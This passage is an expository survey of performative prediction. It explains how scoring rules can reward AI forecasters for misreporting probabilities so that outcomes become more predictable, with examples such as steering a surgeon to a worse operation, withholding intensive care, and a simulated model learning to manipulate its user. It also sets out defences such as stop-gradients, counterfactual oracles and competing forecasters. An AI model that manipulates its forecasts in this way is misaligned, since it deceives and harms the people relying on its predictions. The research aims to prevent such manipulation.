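The slope of the performative risk has two parts. One is how the loss changes with the model while the data stay fixed, and the other is how the loss changes as the model shifts the data. Retraining uses only the first. Fybish and Susnjak describe performative gradient descent, which estimates both parts and uses their sum to update the model. Small steps can still lead to a poor model if the performative risk isn't convex. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this risk can curve downward even when the loss is strongly convex and ρ is below 1.

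Miller and colleagues found conditions that rule this out. The performative risk is convex if ρ is at most 1/2 and the response satisfies mixture dominance. Mixture dominance requires that when a weighted average of two models is deployed, every model does at least as well on the resulting data as on the two models' own data pooled with the same weights. The limit of 1/2 is half the threshold for retraining, and their example with the worst stable model shows that it can't be higher in general.

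For some responses, no limit on ρ is necessary. In the election example, a forecast of a wide margin discourages people from voting, which shifts the actual margin by an amount linear in θ. If the forecast is also linear in θ, so is the forecast error, and the squared and absolute errors are convex in θ however strongly voters respond.

If the performative risk is convex, the deployer can find the optimum by deploying slightly different models and comparing their losses. This takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is now the number of parameters. Miller and colleagues propose a faster method for responses that shift the data linearly:

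1. Deploy randomly chosen models and use linear regression to estimate how the data shift with θ.
2. Deploy the model θ = 0 to collect data without any shift.
3. Add the estimated shift for each candidate model to these data, and choose the candidate with the lowest average loss.

When data points have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters, the number of samples needed falls to the order of d/Δ. For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a thousand instead of a million, ignoring constants. In the simulated credit market from 2020, the faster method settled after a few thousand samples, while the comparison method was still improving after a million. It also reached higher accuracy than gradient methods for finding stable models. But the simulated applicants were designed to shift their features linearly, as the faster method assumes, so the test favored it. A real lender would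 also have to try randomly chosen models on real applicants.

Randomizing among models made stability possible in the cutoff example, but if people react to the model drawn, it can't reduce the performative risk below that of the best single model. The mixture's risk is then the average of PR(θ) over the draws, and an average is never below its smallest term. In the cutoff example, no mixture can have a lower loss than always announcing 1/2. The mixtures that no-regret algorithms find there approach that loss, but Farina and Perdomo note that stable mixtures aren't optimal in general. In Miller and colleagues' example, always deploying 0 is a perfectly stable mixture with the highest possible risk.

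Mixing can help if people react to the odds instead. In the earlier example where the outcome equals the mixture's average, an even mix of 0 and 1 has a lower loss than any single model.

### Paying for accuracy

So far the deployer has chosen the model. Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster, human or AI, who knows the response function f and chooses the forecast to maximize an expected score. They ask whether someone who doesn't know f can choose a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

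Write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the event's true probability is q. A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if no other announcement scores as high as q. Let V(p) = S(p, p) be the expected score of an honest forecast. For a fixed announcement p, the expected score is a straight line in q. Under a proper rule, this line touches the graph of V at q = p and never rises above it. V is therefore convex, and where it has a slope V′,

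S(p, q) = V(p) + V′(p)(q − p).

With the Brier score, which is squared error with a minus sign, V(p) = −p(1 − p). This is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%. Every strictly proper rule has a curved V, so honest forecasts get a higher expected score at some probabilities than at others. This is harmless when the forecaster can't affect the probability.

When the true probability is f(p), the forecaster maximizes S(p, f(p)). Setting its derivative to zero gives

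p − f(p) = f′(p) · V′(p)/V″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. For a forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, this error can be zero only if the response is exactly flat at that forecast or V is at its lowest point there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the probability that any such forecast is both honest and best-scoring is zero.

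The result doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. When the event's probability always equals the forecast, these two forecasts are honest and also get the best Brier score.

### A straight-line response

The size of the error is easy to calculate when the response is a straight line,

f(p) = p\* + L(p − p\*).

The only honest forecast is p\*, as long as L isn't 1. Under the Brier score, V′(p) = 2p − 1 and V″(p) = 2, so the condition for the best forecast becomes

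(1 − L)(p − p\*) = L(p − 1/2).

Solving for the distance from the honest forecast gives

p − p\* = L(2p\* − 1)/(2(1 − 2L)).

This holds if L is below 1/2 and the resulting p lies between 0 and 1. With p\* = 0.7 and L = 0.3, the forecaster announces 85%, and the event's probability becomes 74.5%. (The biased coin is another case of the same formula.) When the formula gives a number above 1, the best forecast is 100%:

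| L | Best-scoring forecast for p\* = 70% | True probability once announced | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |
| 0.375 | 100% | 81.3% | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 97% | 0.030 |

An honest forecast of 70% would have an expected squared error of 0.21 in every row. At L = 0.3, the forecaster's report is wrong by more than ten percentage points, which lowers its expected squared error by less than 0.01. The gap between the forecast and the actual probability is largest in the fourth row and then shrinks, because an influential forecaster who announces 100% raises the actual probability close to 100%.

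Once L exceeds 1/2, the expected squared error curves downward in p, so the forecast with the lowest error is always 0% or 100%. Suppose p\* = 50% and L = 0.6. The expected squared error is then 0.25 − 0.2(p − 1/2)², which is highest at the honest forecast of 50%. A forecast of 100% makes the event 80% likely and has an expected squared error of 0.20. If the forecaster retrains from there, its next forecasts are 80%, 68%, 60.8% and so on toward 50%, and the error rises in every round. Miller and colleagues' example shows the same pattern, with the same threshold of 1/2.

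The formula also covers self-defeating forecasts, where the slope is negative. With p\* = 70% and a slope of −0.3, the best forecast is 66.3%, which raises the true probability to 71.1%. The forecaster now understates the probability because doing so makes the event more certain. The error is about five points, half as large as with a slope of +0.3.

In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% were all honest forecasts, but an AI rewarded under the Brier score would instead forecast a 100% chance of a run. That forecast makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. A depositor might not care about the five-point error, but would care that the scoring rule favors a run.

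### How large the error can get

The error formula also gives a bound for responses that aren't straight lines. If f is differentiable and never steeper than L, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most L times the largest value of |V′/V″|. For the Brier score, this bound is L/2, and the error in the row with L = 0.375 equals it. In simulations with straight-line responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst errors match this bound for every slope up to 0.5 and fall at higher slopes.

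The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, and developers minimize its negative when they train language models to predict text. The bound for this score is about 0.22L, less than half the previous one. With p\* = 0.7 and L = 0.3, the best forecast is about 79.5% and the true probability is 72.8%, so the error is under seven percentage points instead of more than ten. This forecaster also never reports 100% for an uncertain event, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

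These bounds are small where influence is weak. At a slope of 0.04, roughly the sensitivity estimated earlier for the Wisconsin schools, a forecaster scored with the Brier score would be off by at most two percentage points. But the bounds require a smooth response, so they don't apply to a single student whose treatment depends on a cutoff.

A small error also doesn't mean that the forecast is near the honest one. If L is below 1, the best forecast under the Brier score is within L/(2(1 − L)) of the only fixed point, a bound that is useless once L reaches 2/3. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. In one of their examples, the event has an 80% chance if the forecast is 80% or higher, and below that,

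f(p) = 0.8 − 0.97(0.8 − p).

The only honest forecast is 80%, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. Announcing 0% reduces the chance of the event to 2.4% and the expected squared error to 0.024. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find little wrong with the 0% forecast because it is only 2.4 points off, even though it is 80 points from the honest one.

### Choosing a different scoring rule

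Since the error depends on V′/V″, a rule with a small ratio everywhere would keep the forecaster nearly honest. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues use

V(p) = e^(Kp)/K.

Here V′/V″ is 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. When L = 0.3, K = 30 keeps the error within one percentage point. With p\* = 0.7, the forecaster then announces 71.4%, and the true probability is 70.4%. The value of K in their proof is half what their stated bound requires.

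The problem with this rule is that the penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kp), where p is the true probability. At K = 30, if a human forecaster lost a dollar for a one-point overstatement at 25%, they would lose about $3.3 million for the same overstatement at 75%. An AI trained with this rule would have almost no incentive to learn to predict accurately at the lower probabilities.

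Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect to some degree, because the variation in stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The minimum variation they establish is far below what the exponential rule produces. For L = 0.3 and a permitted error of a tenth of a point, the stakes must vary by a factor of more than 20,000 between 25% and 75%. For an error of one point, their result sets no minimum, so a rule with less variation than the exponential rule might achieve that accuracy.

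Adding curvature to the loss, which Perdomo and colleagues recommend for bringing stable and optimal models closer together, doesn't work here. The extra term makes the scoring rule improper, so it rewards wrong forecasts even when forecasts don't influence the outcome.

### Three or more outcomes

With three possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given L. The possible forecasts form a triangle instead of a line, and V is a surface above it. This surface has contour lines along which all honest forecasts get the same score.

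The forecaster's expected score is the height of a plane above the true probabilities. This plane touches the surface at the forecast and is level along the contour there, so a small error in that direction barely lowers the expected score. In the proof, moving the forecast along the contour pushes the true probabilities uphill, where the plane is higher, so the forecaster gains from the error. Changing the scoring rule changes the contours, but some stretch of contour is always straight enough for the forecaster to gain this way.

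The proof rules out a perfect fix, but the minimum error it guarantees is small, so a good fix may still be possible. When L is small, this minimum is about 0.013L, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the individual probabilities.

To see how large errors are under an ordinary scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, scored by a version of the Brier score. Each run drew five probability distributions at random, one per outcome, and the true distribution was their average, weighted by the forecast. They started 1,000 runs and abandoned 52 that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the best-scoring forecast had a mean error of 0.100 by the same measure, which could mean that one outcome's probability is seven points too high and another's seven points too low. A quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The best-scoring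 forecast was on average 0.152 away from the honest forecast.

The forecasts in these simulations had a lot of influence. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues report implies an average L of about 0.56, so the mean error is a poor guide to the error of forecasts that people mostly ignore. Errors also tended to be larger when the honest forecast was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this distance mattered slightly more than L did.

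### Forecasts that steer a decision

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests making a separate forecast for each possible decision. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many infections, and distancing prevents them. As in the cutoff example, no single forecast is correct. But the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Neither prediction affects its own accuracy, provided that the forecast influences infections only through the decision.

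A correct answer now exists, but an ordinary scoring rule may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work that could describe a surgeon choosing between two operations with success rates of 50% and 25%. The surgeon picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25, because the surgeon picks the operation that succeeds half the time. If the forecaster instead gives the better operation a 20% chance of success, the surgeon picks the worse one, and the expected error falls to 0.19. This halves the patient's chance of success, and the false forecast is never checked against an outcome because the surgeon doesn't perform that operation.

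They prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule prevents this kind of misreporting for every way a decision might depend on the forecasts. The exponential rule is not an exception, because it requires a limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecasts, and a tiny difference in the forecasts can flip a choice between two operations.

The surgeon could instead reward the forecaster for the outcome, giving 1 for a successful operation and 0 for a failure. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the surgeon to the worse operation. This alone doesn't reward exact probabilities, so Boeken and colleagues add a proper score, scaled down so that it can never outweigh the difference between the operations' chances of success. The surgeon therefore has to know a minimum for that difference. Alternatively, the surgeon could choose at random, with some probability of choosing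 each operation, and divide the accuracy score by the probability of choosing the operation that was performed. Each forecast then counts equally on average, but some patients get the worse operation.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes the reward for predictable outcomes directly. As in the coin example, only part of the expected squared error, (p − q)², comes from the forecast being wrong, where q is the true probability. If n independent outcomes follow the same forecast p, and a share s of them are 1s, then

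(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

equals (p − q)² on average. Suppose a forecaster announces 85% for 100 similar loans, and 74 borrowers repay. The estimate is 0.0102, close to the 0.0110 that a true rate of 74.5% would give. A forecaster who has to minimize this quantity gains nothing from making repayment more predictable, and does best with an honest forecast if one exists. The formula needs at least two outcomes per forecast, so a lender could use it, but a newspaper predicting a single bank run could not.

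## Choosing among several self-consistent answers

A forecaster with no reason to lie may still have several honest forecasts to choose from. In the bank example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published.

Retraining rules out only the 60% forecast. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the distance to that point by the slope of the response function f, which is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. The distance therefore shrinks around 10% and 90% but grows around 60%. Retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any forecast above 60% it leads to 90%. A newspaper that starts at 59% needs 22 rounds to come within one percentage point of 10%.

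Accuracy doesn't settle the choice either. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score (squared error), 0.09, even though the bank will probably survive in the first case and probably fail in the second. If the lower fixed point were slightly higher, at 11%, its expected error would be 0.098, and an AI that used the Brier score to choose among honest forecasts would pick 90%.

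Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point between two others never scores best, because the expected score of honest forecasts is convex. For a single event, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the highest or the lowest. The exponential rule from the previous section, which keeps forecasts nearly honest, gives higher scores to higher probabilities, so the forecast of a 90% chance of a run scores best. If the designer had applied the rule to the probability that the bank avoids a run, the forecast of a 10% chance of a run would have scored best.

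People may reject the bad fixed points themselves. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), conjecture that fixed points tend to look good to the people who read them. If people read a forecast that an action will turn out badly for them, they won't take that action, so the forecast won't come true. But Rubi and Johannes note an exception when each person gains by acting on bad news, such as by selling shares when others expect a crash. A bank run is another example, since each depositor who expects a run has a reason to withdraw first.

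### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

A stop-gradient makes the training software treat part of a formula as a constant when it calculates how to adjust the model. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson apply one to f(p) in the expected score S(p, f(p)). Training then improves the match between forecast and outcome but ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. With squared error, each update moves the forecast toward f(p) by an amount proportional to f(p) − p, so training can settle only at a fixed point.

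The same is true of repeated retraining, but small steps work better for self-defeating forecasts. They converge near any fixed point where the slope is below 1, even if it is steeply negative, while full retraining needs a slope between −1 and 1. In the earlier example where the probability falls from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%, the slope at 50% is −10, which is too steep for retraining to converge. Steps that cover 5% of the gap between forecast and outcome would more than halve a small distance from 50% each time.

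In the bank example, small steps lead to a forecast of 10% or 90%, depending on the starting point, just as retraining does. The AI then has no incentive to prefer or avoid a run. If the newspaper begins with a model fitted to data from before it published forecasts, a two-point error in that model can decide whether the forecast ends at 10% or 90%.

Treutlein and Hudson consider this kind of training safer if there is a single safe fixed point, or if most fixed points are safe. The newspaper could arrange this by never printing a forecast above 50%, which leaves 10% as the only fixed point. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a more general version, in which the AI must choose from a list of answers that its users already consider safe. But to set its cap, the newspaper would have to know roughly where the fixed points are. If the bank's finances worsened until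 a run was likely whatever the paper printed, the cap would force it to print a forecast that was far too low.

Stop-gradients also constrain only one part of the training process. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search that compares training methods by their total scores can bring the incentive back. Suppose again that the lower fixed point is at 11%, and that a company trains many versions of its AI from different starting points and keeps the most accurate. The company will keep one that forecasts a 90% chance of a run, even if every version learned with a stop-gradient.

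Even without such a search, a model that learned from historical data may behave differently once its forecasts affect events. On data it can't affect, an AI that reports its honest estimate gives the same answers as one that maximizes its expected score. Rubi and Johannes think training may favor honest reporting because it is simpler, needing no further calculation once the AI has an estimate, but the training data alone can't confirm this.

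### Forecasting a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the counterfactual oracle, changes the question so that it has only one answer. With some small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Without an erasure, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

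This forecast has a single correct value even when the public's response has several fixed points or none. In the cutoff example, where every published forecast is wrong, the event still has a definite probability if nobody publishes a forecast.

The drawback is that publishing the forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle answers 30%, the newspaper prints it, and the chance falls to 24.6%. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. Publishing it changed each company's profit to 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast.

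The network learned to predict almost perfectly what each company would earn if no forecast were published. For a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 after the forecast was published. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. Under these rules, once the network has learned to predict profits without a published forecast, the average squared error of its published forecasts can't fall below about 19, so they typically miss by more than 4.

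Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the question falsely assumes nobody will read the answer, since whoever asks it intends to read it. But sometimes this false premise is useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that prevent the outcomes they describe. A regulator, for example, may well want to know the chance of a run if nobody says or does anything.

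The design also breaks down if users ask again after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle may then predict a world in which people read a second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem for two companies with an oracle each. If two newspapers each ask their own oracle about the bank, each oracle predicts as if its own answer were hidden but the other's were in print. Each therefore announces f(q), where q is the other's forecast. For this bank, both can be right only if they announce the same fixed point, so one of 10%, 60% and 90% must still be chosen.

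Training also takes many questions, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the newspaper needs a hundred questions, on average, for each training example. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by placing them only in the world model that the AI uses for planning. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that a plain sequence predictor can replace the reward-driven oracle. With either change, the answer can still be wrong once people read it.

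### Randomizing the decision

If a forecast affects the outcome only through one person's action, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. For example, a regulator might privately ask how likely a bank run is with and without a public deposit guarantee. Each question then has one correct answer, but a forecaster may lie to bring about the action with the more predictable outcome, as in the earlier surgeon example.

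*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a forecaster can gain by lying even when rewarded only for improving on an earlier forecast. Suppose a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the forecast for solar, which is never tested. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting that forecast. The company's chance of a profit falls from 40% to 33%.

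Like the surgeon, the company can remove this incentive by choosing at random and dividing the score by the probability of the action it chose. Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty about every action require giving every action a positive probability. The company must therefore sometimes act against the advice it receives. This may be acceptable for an energy investment, but a regulator would sometimes have to withhold support from a bank even when the AI forecast that support would save it. Withholding support less often also slows learning. If the regulator withholds support once in 10,000 cases, an AI needs about a million cases to see 100 results of withholding it.

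Alternatively, Chen and colleagues propose asking a single expert only for a recommendation and rewarding the expert according to the outcome. This needs no randomization, but the decision maker has to specify how good each outcome is and gets a recommended action instead of a full set of forecasts.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the incentive to steer by scoring two forecasters against each other. Each one's reward is its own accuracy score minus the other's, so the rewards always add up to zero. Under squared error, if the event's true probability is q and the forecasts are p₁ and p₂, the first forecaster's expected reward is

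(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Both forecasters' losses include the same term, q(1 − q), from the event's own unpredictability. This term cancels, so neither forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable. The previous section's method for removing this term needed several outcomes for each forecast, but this one works with a single bank run.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality is above 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is correct, and the forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the patient to miss the extra care. Asking one forecaster for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't help. If it falsely claims that mortality would be above 90% with extra care, the unit withholds that care,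 and the forecast of 90% without it is correct. The forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it forecasts honestly and the patient receives extra care.

Suppose there are two forecasters, and the unit chooses the action with the lowest mortality forecast from either one. One claims 95% mortality with care and the other honestly says 20%. The unit gives the care, and the dishonest forecaster's expected reward is −(0.95 − 0.20)², or about −0.56. Giving the worse action a falsely low mortality forecast also reduces the forecaster's expected reward, because the unit then takes that action and the forecast is scored against the outcome.

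Hudson proves that when the forecasters have the same information, every equilibrium leads to the best action and an honest forecast for that action. Forecasts for other actions may still be wrong, but randomizing can correct them. The decision maker only has to randomize among actions it would find acceptable if it knew the truth, so the hospital never has to withhold care that it knows to be vital. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum form give the required incentive.

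The assumption of equal information is important because a better-informed forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose another patient's mortality risk is 20% with care and 30% without, but one forecaster wrongly believes that it is 60% without. The better-informed forecaster can claim 19% without care. The unit then withholds care, and that forecaster's expected reward is 0.30² − 0.11², or about 0.08. If the forecaster had been honest, the unit would have given care and the expected reward would have been zero, because both forecasters agree about mortality with care.

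Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user chose actions based on the forecasts. Training rewarded the forecasting model for influencing the user's choice, to see whether competition would prevent manipulation. In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself. In another, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

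Without competition, the model became most accurate about the actions the user took. But its average accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the user's results stopped improving. With either form of competition, both the average accuracy and the user's results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between the dropout forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence did. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward, as expected, since the two methods give nearly the same training updates.

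These results come from a small artificial environment where the designers could calculate the effect of every forecast. According to *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, the method is also hard to build into pre-training, where the forecasts don't affect the data.

The bank's depositors can react to the published forecast as well as to a regulator's guarantee. The newspaper could account for this by treating each possible headline as an action. Two AIs would forecast the chance of a run after each headline, and the newspaper would score them only on their forecasts for the headline it printed. It would learn that 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, and an editor could choose 10%. Hudson's search method repeatedly compares two halves of the list of options, so it would need about seven comparisons to search all 101 whole percentages.

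Competition makes the AIs' forecasts honest, but the editor would still have to insist on an honest headline. Printing 1% would lower the chance of a run to 8.1%, so an editor who cared only about preventing a run would prefer that headline to the honest 10%.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig wants to remove the choice among fixed points. The oracle would announce a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. The set can contain one number, many or none. Here f(C) is the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. Announcing the empty set amounts to giving no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline probability without a forecast.

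It isn't enough to require that f(C) belong to C. The sets {10%} and {90%} both pass this test, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities passes too, but tells readers nothing. Heitzig adds a requirement based on how people use a set. Someone who reads "10% or 90%" may settle on 90% and act on that. The answer should therefore contain exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on some part of it, including the empty part. If F(C) is the set of all values f(C′) for subsets C′ of C, the requirement is

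F(C) = C.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists. It relies on one property of F: adding numbers to C creates more subsets and removes none, so F(C) can only grow. The proof goes as follows:

1. Consider every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, the set of all probabilities.
2. Let M contain the numbers that all these sets have in common. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this is true of every such C, F(M) lies inside M.
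3. Apply F again. F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is itself one of the sets from step 1, and M must lie inside it.
4. M and F(M) therefore lie inside each other, so F(M) = M. Every other solution is also one of the sets from step 1, so M is the smallest.

The proof works even if f is discontinuous. Unlike the earlier use of Tarski's theorem, it also works when higher forecasts don't produce higher probabilities, because it orders sets by inclusion instead of ordering forecasts by size. The smallest solution contains the baseline, so it isn't empty. If the forecast has no influence, the smallest solution contains only the ordinary forecast.

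The smallest set can be awkward to report. In Heitzig's main example, a startup has self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% and a baseline of 40%, and a wide range of forecasts unsettles the founder. The smallest set then contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

The choice is simpler if the answer must be an interval. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that retraining reaches from there, provided that f is continuous and never decreases for single forecasts, and that announcing a range only produces probabilities that single forecasts within it could produce. In the bank example, retraining from a baseline of 30% gives 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5% and so on toward 10%, so the answer is "10% to 30%".

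The table compares this interval with other answers for several baselines, assuming depositors respond to ranges as the theorem requires. (The bank's f decreases by about a hundredth of a percentage point for forecasts below 0.7%, but this doesn't affect the intervals.) The last column uses Heitzig's "even-handed" variant, which must include every self-consistent forecast.

| Chance of a run with no forecast | Counterfactual oracle | Retraining from the baseline | Smallest interval | Even-handed interval |
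|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% to 10% | 5% to 90% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% to 30% | 10% to 90% |
| 59% | 59% | 10% | 10% to 59% | 10% to 90% |
| 61% | 61% | 90% | 61% to 90% | 10% to 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% to 95% | 10% to 95% |

The smallest interval joins the counterfactual oracle's answer to the result of retraining. It is narrow when a forecast would change little, and an answer of "5% to 10%" could be useful to a depositor. But like retraining, it depends on the starting point. Baselines of 59% and 61% lead to intervals that don't overlap, so a small error in estimating the baseline could lead the newspaper to print "61% to 90%" and start a run. Heitzig argues that the other fixed points can be left out because people who start from the baseline won't reach them. The even-handed interval avoids this sensitivity but gives depositors almost no information about the bank.

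The smallest interval may also include probabilities that publishing it rules out. Once the newspaper prints "10% to 30%", the chance of a run is between 10% and 24.6% under the theorem's assumptions. The interval extends above 24.6% only because it must include the baseline, which is the chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing.

A more direct rule would be to announce the self-consistent forecast with the least predicted harm. Heitzig notes that Bengio and colleagues include this among possible tie-breaking criteria for their proposed "Scientist AI", which would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. In the bank example, the newspaper would announce 10%, which is accurate and more useful than a range. But someone has to define harm, and the newspaper has to find all the fixed points before it can compare them.

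Finding Heitzig's sets also requires knowing how people would respond to answers that the oracle never gives. If forecasts are whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, including single numbers, but each announcement shows how people respond to only one of them. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other responses. Under the interval theorem's conditions, the responses to single-number forecasts are enough.

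The construction still works when no single forecast is self-consistent, although the interval theorem no longer applies. In the intensive care example, the baseline is 90% mortality, so the smallest set must contain 90%. It must also contain 20%, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care. Any response to one or both of these numbers results in one of them again, so the answer is {20%, 90%}. These are the correct forecasts with and without extra care, but the set doesn't show which is which. As an interval, the answer becomes "20% to 90%". In the cutoff example, the smallest interval is 0% to 100%, which is uninformative.

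Even an answer with both numbers may leave out the oracle's actual prediction. If the hospital acts on the midpoint of {20%, 90%}, which is 55%, it withholds the extra care. An oracle that can predict this response can also predict that mortality will be 90%. But if it announced 90% instead, the patient would receive the extra care and mortality would be 20%.
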